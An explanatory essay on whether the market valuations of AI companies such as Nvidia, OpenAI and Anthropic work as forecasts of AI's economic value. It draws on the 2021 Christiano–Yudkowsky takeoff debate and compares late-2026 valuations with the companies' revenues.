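# AI company valuations as forecasts of future AI value

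## What is a company's market value a forecast of?

A company's market value is the price investors currently put on all of its ownership. People buy shares for the money they expect to get from them in later years, so the price is a kind of forecast that investors have staked money on. In the mid-2020s, some of the highest market values belonged to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) or supply its builders. In October 2025, Nvidia, which designs the chips that run many AI systems, became the first company worth more than $5 trillion, according to Yanatma's *Nvidia surpasses Germany* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have raised money at valuations far above what they earn in a year.

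The market values of AI companies are closer to a measure of what investors think AI will do for certain shareholders than of what AI has done to the economy so far, though commentators often treat them as the latter.

### Where the number comes from

A listed company's market capitalization is its publicly quoted share price multiplied by its number of shares. If a company has a billion shares and the last one sold for $50, its market capitalization is $50 billion, even though only a small fraction of the shares changed hands that day and nobody has paid that much for the whole company. An owner who tried to sell a large part of it at once would push the price down.

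A private company has no daily share price, so its published value usually comes from its latest funding round. Investors buy new shares, and the company or the press multiplies the price per share by the total number of shares, old and new, to get the post-money valuation. If investors pay $10 billion for 5% of a company, its post-money valuation is $200 billion, though investors paid only $10 billion in that round. The headline values of OpenAI and Anthropic have come from rounds like this.

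The multiplication values every share the same as the newest one, but other shares are often worth less. New investors in a startup typically get preferred shares, with protections that the common shares of founders and employees lack. Suppose a startup sells a 10% stake for $100 million and promises the buyers their money back before anyone else gets anything. The firm will turn out to be worth either $1 billion or $200 million, with even odds. The buyers get $100 million either way, because their stake entitles them to a tenth of the $1 billion and the promise entitles them to the first $100 million of the $200 million. So $100 million is a fair price for their stake, ignoring the time they wait to be paid. The post-money valuation is $1 billion, but the firm is worth $600 million on average.

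Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, applied a model of this kind to 135 US unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Using the terms in the companies' legal filings, they found that post-money valuations averaged 48% above fair value and that 14 were more than double it. At fair value, 65 of the 135 were no longer unicorns. A working-paper version, with slightly different totals, reported that about 14% of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a return if the company went public, 24% had let them veto a stock-market listing at a reduced price, and 32% had put them ahead of all other investors. The sample predates the AI boom, so the 48% figure can't be used to correct the valuations of OpenAI or Anthropic, but reported valuations should still be too high wherever new investors get better terms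 than old ones.

### Why a firm without profits can be worth billions

Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime and because later money may never arrive. The yearly rate at which investors mark down future money is the discount rate, and it includes a reward for bearing risk. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth about $39. A share's price, in the standard theory, comes from doing this to every future payment and adding up the results:

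P = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here P is the price today, r is the discount rate, and CFₜ is the cash investors expect the company to generate for its owners in year t, after costs and investments. The formula divides each year's cash flow by (1 + r)ᵗ and adds up the results for every year the company lasts.

The early terms in the formula can be negative. For example, a firm might lose $2 billion a year for five years, with its owners covering the losses, and then make $10 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits will be worth $100 billion five years from now, since $100 billion invested at 10% yields $10 billion a year. Today they are worth $100 billion divided by 1.1⁵, or $62.1 billion. The losses reduce that by $7.6 billion in today's money, so the firm is worth $54.5 billion, and an investor can reasonably pay that much before it has made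 any profit.

The firm's value is very sensitive to when the profits arrive, and about as sensitive to the discount rate. If the profits start five years later and the losses continue until then, the value falls to $26.3 billion. If investors accept a return of 8% a year instead of 10%, the original firm is worth $77.1 billion, even though their profit forecast hasn't changed. Anyone who wants to infer expected profits from a price therefore has to assume a discount rate first. The value also depends on distant profits. At a 10% discount rate, about 39% of the $62.1 billion that the profits contribute comes from profits more than fifteen years away.

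The cash flows in the formula are averages over all possible outcomes, which matters a lot for AI companies. Suppose the firm in the example instead has a one-in-five chance of making $50 billion a year from the sixth year on, and otherwise makes nothing and closes. The average is still $10 billion a year, so at the same discount rate the firm is still worth $54.5 billion. But five years later it will be worth either $500 billion or zero, and zero is four times as likely. Investors can therefore put a high price on a company that they think will probably fail.

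P is also limited as a forecast because it includes only cash that reaches the owners. Economists use the term value capture for the share of a technology's total benefit that its makers keep as profit, and that share can be small. If a coding assistant saves its users $100 billion a year and earns its maker $10 billion, the maker's share price reflects only the $10 billion. P can also overstate a technology's total benefit. A chatbot that takes $10 billion a year of advertising profit from a search engine adds that amount to its owner's profit but may add very little to the economy's total output.

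### Nvidia is not bigger than Germany

Market value is a stock, a quantity measured at a moment, such as the price of a house. A flow is measured over a period, such as a year's rent on that house. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, is a flow, and so is every other measure of realized output, meaning what people have already made or done.

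Journalists often compare companies' market capitalizations with countries' GDP. In mid-May 2026 Yanatma compared Nvidia's market capitalization of $5.7 trillion with the International Monetary Fund's projection of $5.45 trillion for Germany's 2026 GDP, and concluded that the company now exceeded the German economy. The article also compared the five largest US companies, at $20.81 trillion, with the five largest European economies, at $18.14 trillion. It ends by noting that market capitalization and GDP measure different things. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Hits $5.5 Trillion* (2026) made the same comparison between Nvidia and Germany a few days earlier and acknowledges that it is imperfect.

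Comparing Nvidia's market value with Germany's GDP is unfair because GDP measures one year of production, while market value is the present value of all the cash that investors expect the company to generate for as long as it exists. One fair alternative is to compare annual figures. Nvidia had revenue of nearly $216 billion in its latest fiscal year, 24/7 Wall St. reports. That is about 4% of Germany's GDP, and even 4% is too high, because GDP includes only value added, so Nvidia's payments to the manufacturers of its chips would have to be subtracted first. The other is to compare Nvidia's market value with the price of the right to all of Germany's future output. Nobody trades that right, but at a 10% discount rate and with no growth it would be worth ten times a year's GDP.

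Most of Nvidia's $5.5 trillion price was for what buyers expected to happen more than two years ahead. In the same fiscal year, the company had $96.6 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. The price was about 57 times that amount. Analysts expected over $400 billion more in the next two years, which would cover only about 7% of the price even without discounting.

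Changes in a price can mislead in the same way. Nvidia's value rose by roughly $700 billion between the day it first passed $5 trillion and the middle of May 2026, but none of that rise is output, and GDP excludes gains in share prices. Investors only had to expect more profit, expect it sooner, or accept a lower return. Part of a rise may reflect no change of opinion. The loss-making firm in the example above would go from $54.5 billion to $62 billion in its first year because its profits were a year closer and its owners had put in another $2 billion.

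### How good a forecast?

The main reason to take share prices seriously as forecasts is the efficient market hypothesis. The hypothesis, as summarized by the CFA Institute in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (2003), is that prices immediately reflect new information, so investors can't earn excess returns by studying past prices or company accounts. This happens because investors compete to profit from information. If public information made it clear that a $100 share would be worth $120 next month, investors would buy it now and push the price towards $120 until the opportunity was gone. Ball (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, writes that competitive markets "ruthlessly exploit all available information" when setting prices.

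The efficient market hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions, and a modest one is enough here: prices reflect the available information and are hard to beat without taking more risk. In a passage quoted by Evidence Investor, the economist Burton Malkiel uses a randomly selected portfolio of comparable risk as the benchmark. The hypothesis has serious critics, including some economists who stress investor psychology and some econometricians who argue that returns are to a considerable extent predictable. Malkiel (2003) reviewed their evidence in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* and concluded that stock markets are more efficient and less predictable than much of the then-recent academic work suggested.

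Prices can still turn out to be wrong. In the one-in-five example, $54.5 billion was the best forecast anyone could make, and buyers would lose everything four times out of five. Many people blamed the hypothesis after the 2008 financial crisis, but a crash alone is weak evidence against it. To refute it, a critic would have to show that information available beforehand pointed to the crash clearly enough for investors to profit.

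This is hard to check for AI companies. With a hundred unrelated companies, one could see whether the good surprises roughly balance the bad ones. But there is only one AI boom, and the companies in it depend on many of the same facts, including how capable the models become, how soon, and how much customers will pay for them. If investors have misjudged those facts, the error affects every AI company at once, and averaging across companies doesn't remove it. The hypothesis also applies less well to post-money valuations, since a few buyers negotiate them in private and a sceptic usually has no way to bet against the company.

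### Why valuations came into the takeoff debate

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which it sharply speeds up economic growth. Gradualists expect AI progress to be continuous, with large economic effects before AI surpasses humans at nearly everything. Discontinuity proponents expect an abrupt jump to superhuman AI that earlier economic effects may not signal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side from the economist Robin Hanson to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who adopted some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones in a 2018 post. Eliezer Yudkowsky is their best-known opponent. Older writing often calls the gradualist scenario "slow takeoff", which is confusing because, as *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* points out, a smooth takeoff could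 well be faster in calendar time. AI would help build more AI throughout a smooth takeoff, whereas in an abrupt one developers make little serious use of it for that until near the end.

On the gradualist view, AI should have large economic effects before it becomes superhuman, so people can look for those effects in advance. A multi-trillion-dollar valuation reflects what investors expect, so it can look like one of these effects before output has changed at all. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* asked whether shares in Google and similar companies might rise on the prospect of AI windfalls even if actual output did not.

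The same high price could have several explanations. AI revenue might be climbing steadily, as gradualists expect, with investors extrapolating that growth. Or investors might foresee a jump and hope to profit from it, while little happens in the economy until then. Or they might be paying for ordinary growth in chip and software sales, and a jump would surprise them as much as everyone else. To tell these apart, we need to know how revenue and output changed while the price rose.

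## What did gradualists and their opponents predict about money?

Most of the predictions come from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano and from written conversations in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The participants were arguing about how AI would transform or end the world, and discussed money partly because they could hope to measure it. They made claims about output, revenue, investment and company valuations, often within a few lines of each other.

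### Output

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in four years at about 19%, and in one year at 100%. A slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about six times the usual 3% before output first doubles in a single year.

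Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the real thing. He expected AI that raises output by, say, 50% in a year to come before AI that doubles it, probably by years. Investors would have a strong motive to build the weaker AI. If someone could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, he argued, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone else to spend half as much six months earlier. That weaker AI would transform the world but not take it over, and its owners would collect "6 months of absurd profits".

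This depends on half the money buying something nearly as useful. Yudkowsky denied that claim in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a conversation that MIRI, the AI safety institute where he worked, published that year. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He also compared two almost identical nuclear piles. If each neutron releases 0.999 further neutrons on average, the chain reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without limit.

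Even a takeoff that passes Christiano's test may give little warning in the output figures. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people completely, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and supposes that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from 1/81 of human output, and total output slightly more than doubles, including ordinary growth in human output. The takeoff therefore passes the test, but two years before AI matches human output, it makes up only a tenth of the total. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin with AI at an eighth of human output. Total output would have risen only about 13% over the previous four years, plus ordinary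 growth, so the takeoff would fail the test.

Yudkowsky's main scenario was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He thought GDP was very hard to shift, because it adds up so many activities and because regulators and slow institutions would keep useful AI out of most of them. His example was vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day but can't sell for years. Christiano expected growth to speed up more gradually, but he still put roughly 30% on GDP doubling in one year without first doubling over four years.

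In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people could lose their last chance to avert an AI catastrophe well before or well after world economic growth speeds up, and that before was more likely. If it happens before, economic statistics might look normal while people could still avert the catastrophe. This is a reason not to use GDP as a warning sign, but it applies less directly to share prices, which can move before output does.

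The two sides got closest to a bet on this on 22 September 2021, in a conversation between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then an AI forecaster at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be evidence for his view if it came before any economic boom. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet even at 80%, partly because growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. Christiano later added that he would find such a proof "not that surprising", so it would be only weak evidence against his view.

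### Revenue

Christiano expected AI revenue to start small and keep growing. He guessed that the value of Codex, OpenAI's then recently released coding model, would quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually, reaching at most about $320 million a year after five years. He thought the AI industry as a whole could get to a few hundred billion dollars a year fairly smoothly, just by redirecting existing technology research. He expected revenues to "probably" be in the trillions before the end.

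He cared less about the amounts than about the absence of sudden jumps. He said he would be surprised whenever a research project produced something worth far more than it cost. He argued that if a small project could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should occasionally appear just as suddenly, and he saw none.

Yudkowsky answered that a world-ending system could come even if no earlier system with 90% of its technology had earned a trillion dollars. He argued that regulation would stop the earlier systems from earning much, but a superhuman AI wouldn't need anyone's permission. So he could expect a sudden leap in capability without expecting one in sales. Christiano said this was the main thing he had learned from the conversation. He said it removed many of the predictions they might have tested, because money was their only general way of agreeing that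 something was a big deal.

Large revenues wouldn't have refuted Yudkowsky either. Asked about a world ten years later in which AI was important but not yet general, he listed AI companions as a possible hundred-billion-dollar industry. He could also imagine chatbots making trillions in profit by persuading hundreds of millions of people to hand over much of their income, though he didn't expect it. He compared this to Bitcoin, which grew to a trillion dollars by escaping regulators. He understood Christiano to be predicting improvement across the whole economy, and he doubted that. Revenue from a few lightly regulated products, however large, is therefore weak evidence for one view over the other.

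The researcher Carl Shulman thought Yudkowsky had overestimated how much regulators could block, and in their exchange on 21 September he went through US output sector by sector. Software was worth close to half a trillion dollars a year, and almost nobody regulated how programmers worked. Finance was worth over a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management. Manufacturing was worth trillions, and companies could put new factories in friendly jurisdictions. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve more clients. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman had listed reasons for optimism without a way to decide how much to allow for things going wrong. Shulman replied that past growth figures already include the usual amount of stupidity, so a forecast based on them does too.

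Shulman thought AI at roughly human level would lead in less than a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But he also thought that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out before that", from systems that were less generally intelligent than people but had far more experience. I find this the most useful of the four positions for thinking about AI companies, because it implies that AI sales would grow before a fast takeoff as well as before a slow one.

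Yudkowsky also argued that if several companies sell similar coding models, competition may keep their earnings far below the value of the work the models do, and better models may not narrow that gap much. Jumps in usefulness could then not show up in any company's income.

### Investment

In 2021 Christiano estimated that research spending was about $10 billion a year on AI and about $100 billion on computer hardware. He expected trillions before the end, with Google alone spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research by the time things got crazy. Yudkowsky asked whether people would invest this much because profits were already in the trillions or because they hoped for such profits later. Christiano answered that it would be "largely in hopes of future profit", though revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Because the gradualist forecast included heavy spending ahead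 of profits, such spending isn't evidence against it.

Christiano thought heavy investment makes sudden leaps harder. He believed DeepMind's program AlphaGo had leapt ahead at the board game Go in 2016 because hardly anyone had previously spent much on the problem. Once an industry has spent trillions, its researchers have found the easy improvements, and a newcomer would struggle to get far ahead. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, or if AI could replace programmers while investors still put little into improving it.

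In their conversation of 20 and 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how much would be spent on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of what people can. Yudkowsky said that spending on a single AGI project would start to be weak evidence for Christiano's view once it passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Christiano also estimated around $10 trillion for the whole effort, including chips, data centres and research, but he acknowledged that he had already read Yudkowsky's guess of what his estimate would be, which was the same figure.

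The next day Yudkowsky repeated both thresholds, now for the cost of training one model, and added a third, $20 million a year in pay for ordinary good programmers. He complained that these outcomes could only count as wins for Christiano. His own theory allowed both large and small investments, so a few years of low AI spending would have done little to test it. Christiano, however, said that slow growth in AI overall would count significantly against his own view.

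Yudkowsky also thought that trillions of dollars of investment were compatible with a sudden ending. The money could go into what everyone took to be AI research, while the system that mattered was "a weird prototype off to one side of that". He compared this to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which was a tiny part of the world's spending on better transport. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had little effect on travel for years, and that large effects came only when many people were investing in aircraft. They disagreed about whether a prototype could matter before anyone had scaled it up, which can't be determined from total investment.

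### Company valuations

Christiano listed "massive speculative rises in AI company valuations" among the signs that things were getting crazy. These rises would pay for putting a significant fraction of world output into AI research. Companies would sell shares at high prices and spend the money on chips and researchers. He was therefore predicting that high prices would help cause fast progress as well as reflect it. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant higher than Tesla or Bitcoin, and pointed out that both had soared without much effect on the supply of houses or steel.

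Christiano's most specific figure is harder to interpret. He thought that by the time AI took over the work of improving AI, producing and developing hardware and software would make up 10–20% of GDP, and that "alien accountants" visiting Earth would value the companies involved at 80% of GDP or more. Like the comparison between Nvidia and Germany, this compares a stock (the companies' value) with a flow (annual output). Read literally, it values the companies at only four to eight years of their output, which seems low for firms about to dominate the economy, so he may have meant 80% of the value of everything. The alien accountants presumably know what the technology is about to do, and Christiano didn't claim that human investors would price the companies the same way.

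In the same conversation he used share prices as an argument. He had bet a lot of money on AI companies, relative to his modest wealth, and the bet had paid off. He suggested that the companies' continued rise should surprise Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky was predicting they wouldn't reach "tens of trillions of valuation" before the end. Yudkowsky didn't accept the prediction, and answered that Nate Soares, a colleague who broadly shared his views, had also invested in AI companies. By mid-May 2026 the five largest US companies were worth $20.81 trillion together, so on a generous count valuations have reached the tens of trillions. But this is evidence against Yudkowsky's view only to the extent that he had ruled it out, and it's not clear that he had.

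It was harder to predict which companies would profit from AI than to predict that AI would be valuable. Christiano said that Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost, that competitors would erode the markup, and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already moved most of his own Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies, which had gained 50% over the previous year while Nvidia gained 70%. He said he liked the bet even more for the following year. Four years later Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

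Shulman also discussed Nvidia, where he came closest to inferring a forecast from a price. Its shares had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014, and the market valued it at more than twice as much as Intel. Shulman said that this valuation required "more crazy growth" but was "still short of singularity". The price implied that investors in 2021 expected a very good chip business, but not necessarily that they expected AI to remake the economy. He predicted that use of AI chips would keep growing enormously and that the buyers would profit from them, though he thought other producers might overtake Nvidia. Yudkowsky found the growth plausible, partly because it was already happening and partly because the chips could be used at the fringes of the economy without speeding up much other production.

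### Would investors see it coming?

Christiano's argument depends on investors noticing profitable opportunities early, and Yudkowsky thought they often don't. His example was Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company whose troubles shook markets in September 2021. He had read about it several weeks earlier and thought related shares should have declined smoothly as the news spread. He also thought investors had reacted late to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Many people can trade shares at little cost, but few can build an AI company. He asked why the economic effects of AI should arrive early and smoothly if even share prices move abruptly.

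Christiano replied that the market as a whole had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself. Sudden falls don't prove that investors were slow, because a company in trouble may still be rescued, and even investors who judge the chance of a rescue correctly will see the price drop sharply when the news is bad. Cotra said that companies were using AI to write routine code and manage their computers, and that markets were already "pricing in huge further increases".

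If she was right and progress is continuous, valuations should rise years before most of the output appears. Buyers would see AI revenue growing, estimate its future growth, and pay for the later profits in advance. Prices could rise quickly or slowly even if the technology improved steadily, depending on when buyers became convinced.

If progress is discontinuous and nobody foresees the jump, prices won't reflect it, however high or low they are. This case best fits Yudkowsky's main scenario, so a calm stock market wouldn't have reassured him.

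A jump that investors foresee could move prices either way. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 billion as an ordinary business, and investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of a sudden jump to superhuman AI. If the company would own the result and be worth $5 trillion in today's money, its value rises to $590 billion. If the jump would instead kill everyone, or all the profits would go to a rival, its value falls to about $90 billion. Shares in technology companies often fall by more than that 10% in a bad month, so investors' hopes of a jump should be much easier to see in prices than their fears of one.

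It is also hard to profit from expecting a catastrophe. Yudkowsky remarked that at the very end "bets can no longer settle", so a person gains nothing by betting against the market if the payment would come too late to spend. Christiano made a related point when they discussed selling insurance against crashes, saying that when betting dollars he would give more weight to the outcomes in which dollars were worth more. An investor who reasons this way largely ignores the futures in which money becomes useless and invests for the others. That would explain why Soares could share Yudkowsky's expectations and still own AI companies.

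## How much AI value had been priced in, and how much had been produced, by late 2026?

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky could only guess what AI companies would earn. By late 2026, the companies' sales could be compared with their valuations, which were far larger. In early December 2026, investors valued Nvidia at over $3 trillion and Anthropic at over $1 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic together had sold about $27 billion of services in the third quarter.

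### What investors were paying

Nvidia's market capitalization was at a record of nearly $6 trillion in early October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value*, 2026). By the close on 30 October it had fallen to $4.93 trillion, behind Apple's (The Straits Times, *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company*, 2026). It closed at $3.66 trillion on 2 December (卢, *英伟达市值一夜蒸发7900亿元*, 2026). Two days later the shares dropped 9% in morning trading, which reduced the company's value to $3.30 trillion (每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%*, 2026). That was about 45% below the October record.

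OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). In the autumn it discussed a new round at $1.4 trillion, then lowered this to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Some investors had cut their allocations, and the terms could still change. So $1.25 trillion was mainly an asking price, and $852 billion was still the valuation in OpenAI's last completed round. Reports disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but the difference is less than 2%.

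Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026 that valued it at $380 billion, and a later private round valued it at $965 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). It then sold shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of nearly $1.75 trillion. It had taken over xAI, which develops the Grok models, but investors were also paying for rockets and satellites, so the valuation can't be compared directly with AI sales.

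### Why Anthropic has two valuations

*Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading. At $83 a share, the shares in existence would be worth only about $1.1 trillion.

Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, traced the gap to the share counts in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale, worth between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion at the $70 to $78 a share it was then proposing. But it had also promised shares it had not yet issued, through options, which let the holder buy shares at a preset price, and restricted stock units, which usually turn into shares once an employee has stayed long enough. Including these raises the value to about $1.3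 trillion at the middle of the price range and $1.4 trillion at the top, which implies nearly 18 billion shares. At $83 a share, the same count gives about $1.5 trillion.

The larger share count, which includes promised shares, is more useful to someone buying a single share because the same profits will eventually be split among those shares too. Using it somewhat overstates the price of the whole company, because option holders must pay for their shares and some employees will leave before receiving theirs.

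Valuations are comparable only if they count shares the same way. Published market capitalizations such as Nvidia's normally include only outstanding shares, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is $1.1 trillion. Private valuations usually include options as well, so the $965 billion from Anthropic's last private round should be compared with $1.5 trillion. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose by about 55% between that round and its IPO, with part of the increase coming from new shareholders' cash. Comparing $965 billion with $1.1 trillion would understate the rise, putting it at about 13%.

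Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, valued the company at more than $2 trillion at that price, which requires the larger share count. Counting only outstanding shares, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed that day at just over $97 and were above $110 again on 1 December.

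According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), investors bought about 1.44 billion shares, so the headline values apply the price per share paid for roughly 11% of the outstanding shares to all the others.

### What the companies had sold and earned

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, a quarter that ended a few weeks before its share price collapsed. That was about twice as much as a year earlier and 20% more than in the previous quarter. Its revenue for the four quarters to that date was $361.7 billion, compared with the $215.9 billion it reported for its last full fiscal year.

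Nvidia's net income in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, close to what its $77.5 billion operating income (the profit from its ordinary business) would leave after tax at the 16–18% rate it expects. In the first quarter of the fiscal year, its net income of $58.3 billion was higher than its operating income of $53.5 billion, so it must have had other income, most likely gains on shares it owns in other companies.

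Nvidia announced these results on 17 November. On 4 December its shares fell after a report that it was delaying its 10-Q, the full quarterly report that listed US companies must file (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026). Outside auditors review a 10-Q before the company files it. A delay doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but until Nvidia files the 10-Q, the third-quarter profit figure is based only on its own announcement.

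Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which was still very fast. The company still made a net loss, though a smaller one than in the second quarter.

OpenAI is private and publishes less. EconoTimes put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, but warned that the two companies' accounting differs. For example, OpenAI more often buys its chips and servers, while Anthropic mostly rents computing capacity. OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That is more than the $40 billion its third-quarter revenue would imply, because sales grew during the quarter. But the run rate hadn't changed in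 two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributed an upward revision of the figure partly to business investment in AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and about average for the period since the Second World War.

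| | Price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Close to $6tn (early October 2026, record); $4.93tn (30 October); $3.66tn (2 December); $3.30tn (morning of 4 December) | Revenue $115.8bn, net income $65.3bn (quarter to 25 October 2026) |
| OpenAI | $852bn (March 2026 round); $1.25tn (sought, October–November) | Revenue about $10bn, operating loss 24 times Anthropic's (third quarter); run rate about $50bn (end of November) |
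| Anthropic | $380bn (February 2026 round); $965bn (last private round); about $1.1tn, or $1.5tn with promised shares (IPO price, 19 November) | Revenue $16.96bn, with a net loss (third quarter) |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Nearly $1.75tn (June 2026 IPO) | – |
| US economy | – | Output up at a 4.3% annual rate (third quarter); output per hour up 2.1% in a year |

Adding up either column would count some things twice. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic, so Nvidia's value already includes part of Anthropic's. The revenues overlap too, because Anthropic pays some of its revenue to cloud companies, which pay some of that to Nvidia.

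### A chain of bets

When a law firm pays Anthropic to use Claude, Anthropic spends part of the money on renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company buys those computers from Nvidia or another supplier, and Nvidia pays the factories that make its chips. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue in that quarter. Of the data centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, and $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds and from industrial and other business customers.

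Nvidia's revenue is mostly its customers' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If a cloud company buys $100 of chips, Nvidia records $100 of revenue at once and, at its gross margin of about 75%, a gross profit of $75. The cloud company records a $100 asset rather than a loss. If it expects the chips to last five years, it will typically charge $20 a year against its profits. In the first year, the two companies together can report $55 of profit from the chips before anybody has paid for an AI service.

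If the chips then earn nothing, Nvidia has made $75 over five years and its customer has lost $100, so together they have lost the $25 it cost to make the chips. Nvidia's profit is real in this example, because it has the cash, but that cash came from its customer. The two companies can make a combined profit only if people outside the chain pay enough for AI services.

By late 2026 those outside payments were still small compared with the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter was about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same months. This comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways, since Nvidia's customers also use its chips to serve other AI developers and to run their own products, and a chip bought in October can earn money for several years. But it leaves out what customers spend on buildings, electricity and other companies' chips,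 which would widen the gap.

The commitments extend much further into the future. Anthropic had promised $900.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and some of the capacity depends on financing that Anthropic doesn't control. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Each company in the chain is betting that the next will still want the capacity when it arrives, and all of them are betting on the same final customers. The next section covers the prices and costs that determine how much those customers would have to pay.

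Nvidia is especially exposed because its sales depend on how fast its customers expand. If a cloud company with 100 racks of chips buys 50 more in one year and 25 more the next, its orders halve, ignoring replacements, even though it is running 17% more racks. Nvidia's revenue could therefore fall sharply while AI use keeps growing.

Suppliers also finance their customers. Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic has also agreed to buy computing capacity from Google, among others. When a supplier invests in a customer, the money can come back as orders, which makes the supplier's revenue weaker evidence of outside demand. But even if the whole $26 billion went straight to Nvidia, it would cover less than 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter, so this deal can't account for much of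 Nvidia's growth. Similar deals elsewhere in the industry could add to the effect.

### How GDP records the spending

Economists usually add up GDP by type of spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Data centres and the chips inside them count as investment. Imports are subtracted because the other terms already include them, and GDP is meant to measure only domestic production.

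Suppose a US cloud company spends $100 on a data centre, of which $60 buys equipment from Taiwan and $40 pays American builders, electricians and engineers. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so US GDP rises by $40. If all the money had gone on imported equipment, GDP would not have changed. Nvidia's chips are harder to account for, because foreign factories make them but much of their price pays for American design. Statisticians should credit the design to the United States, for example as an export to the foreign manufacturer, but they may not catch all of it when the goods never pass through an American factory.

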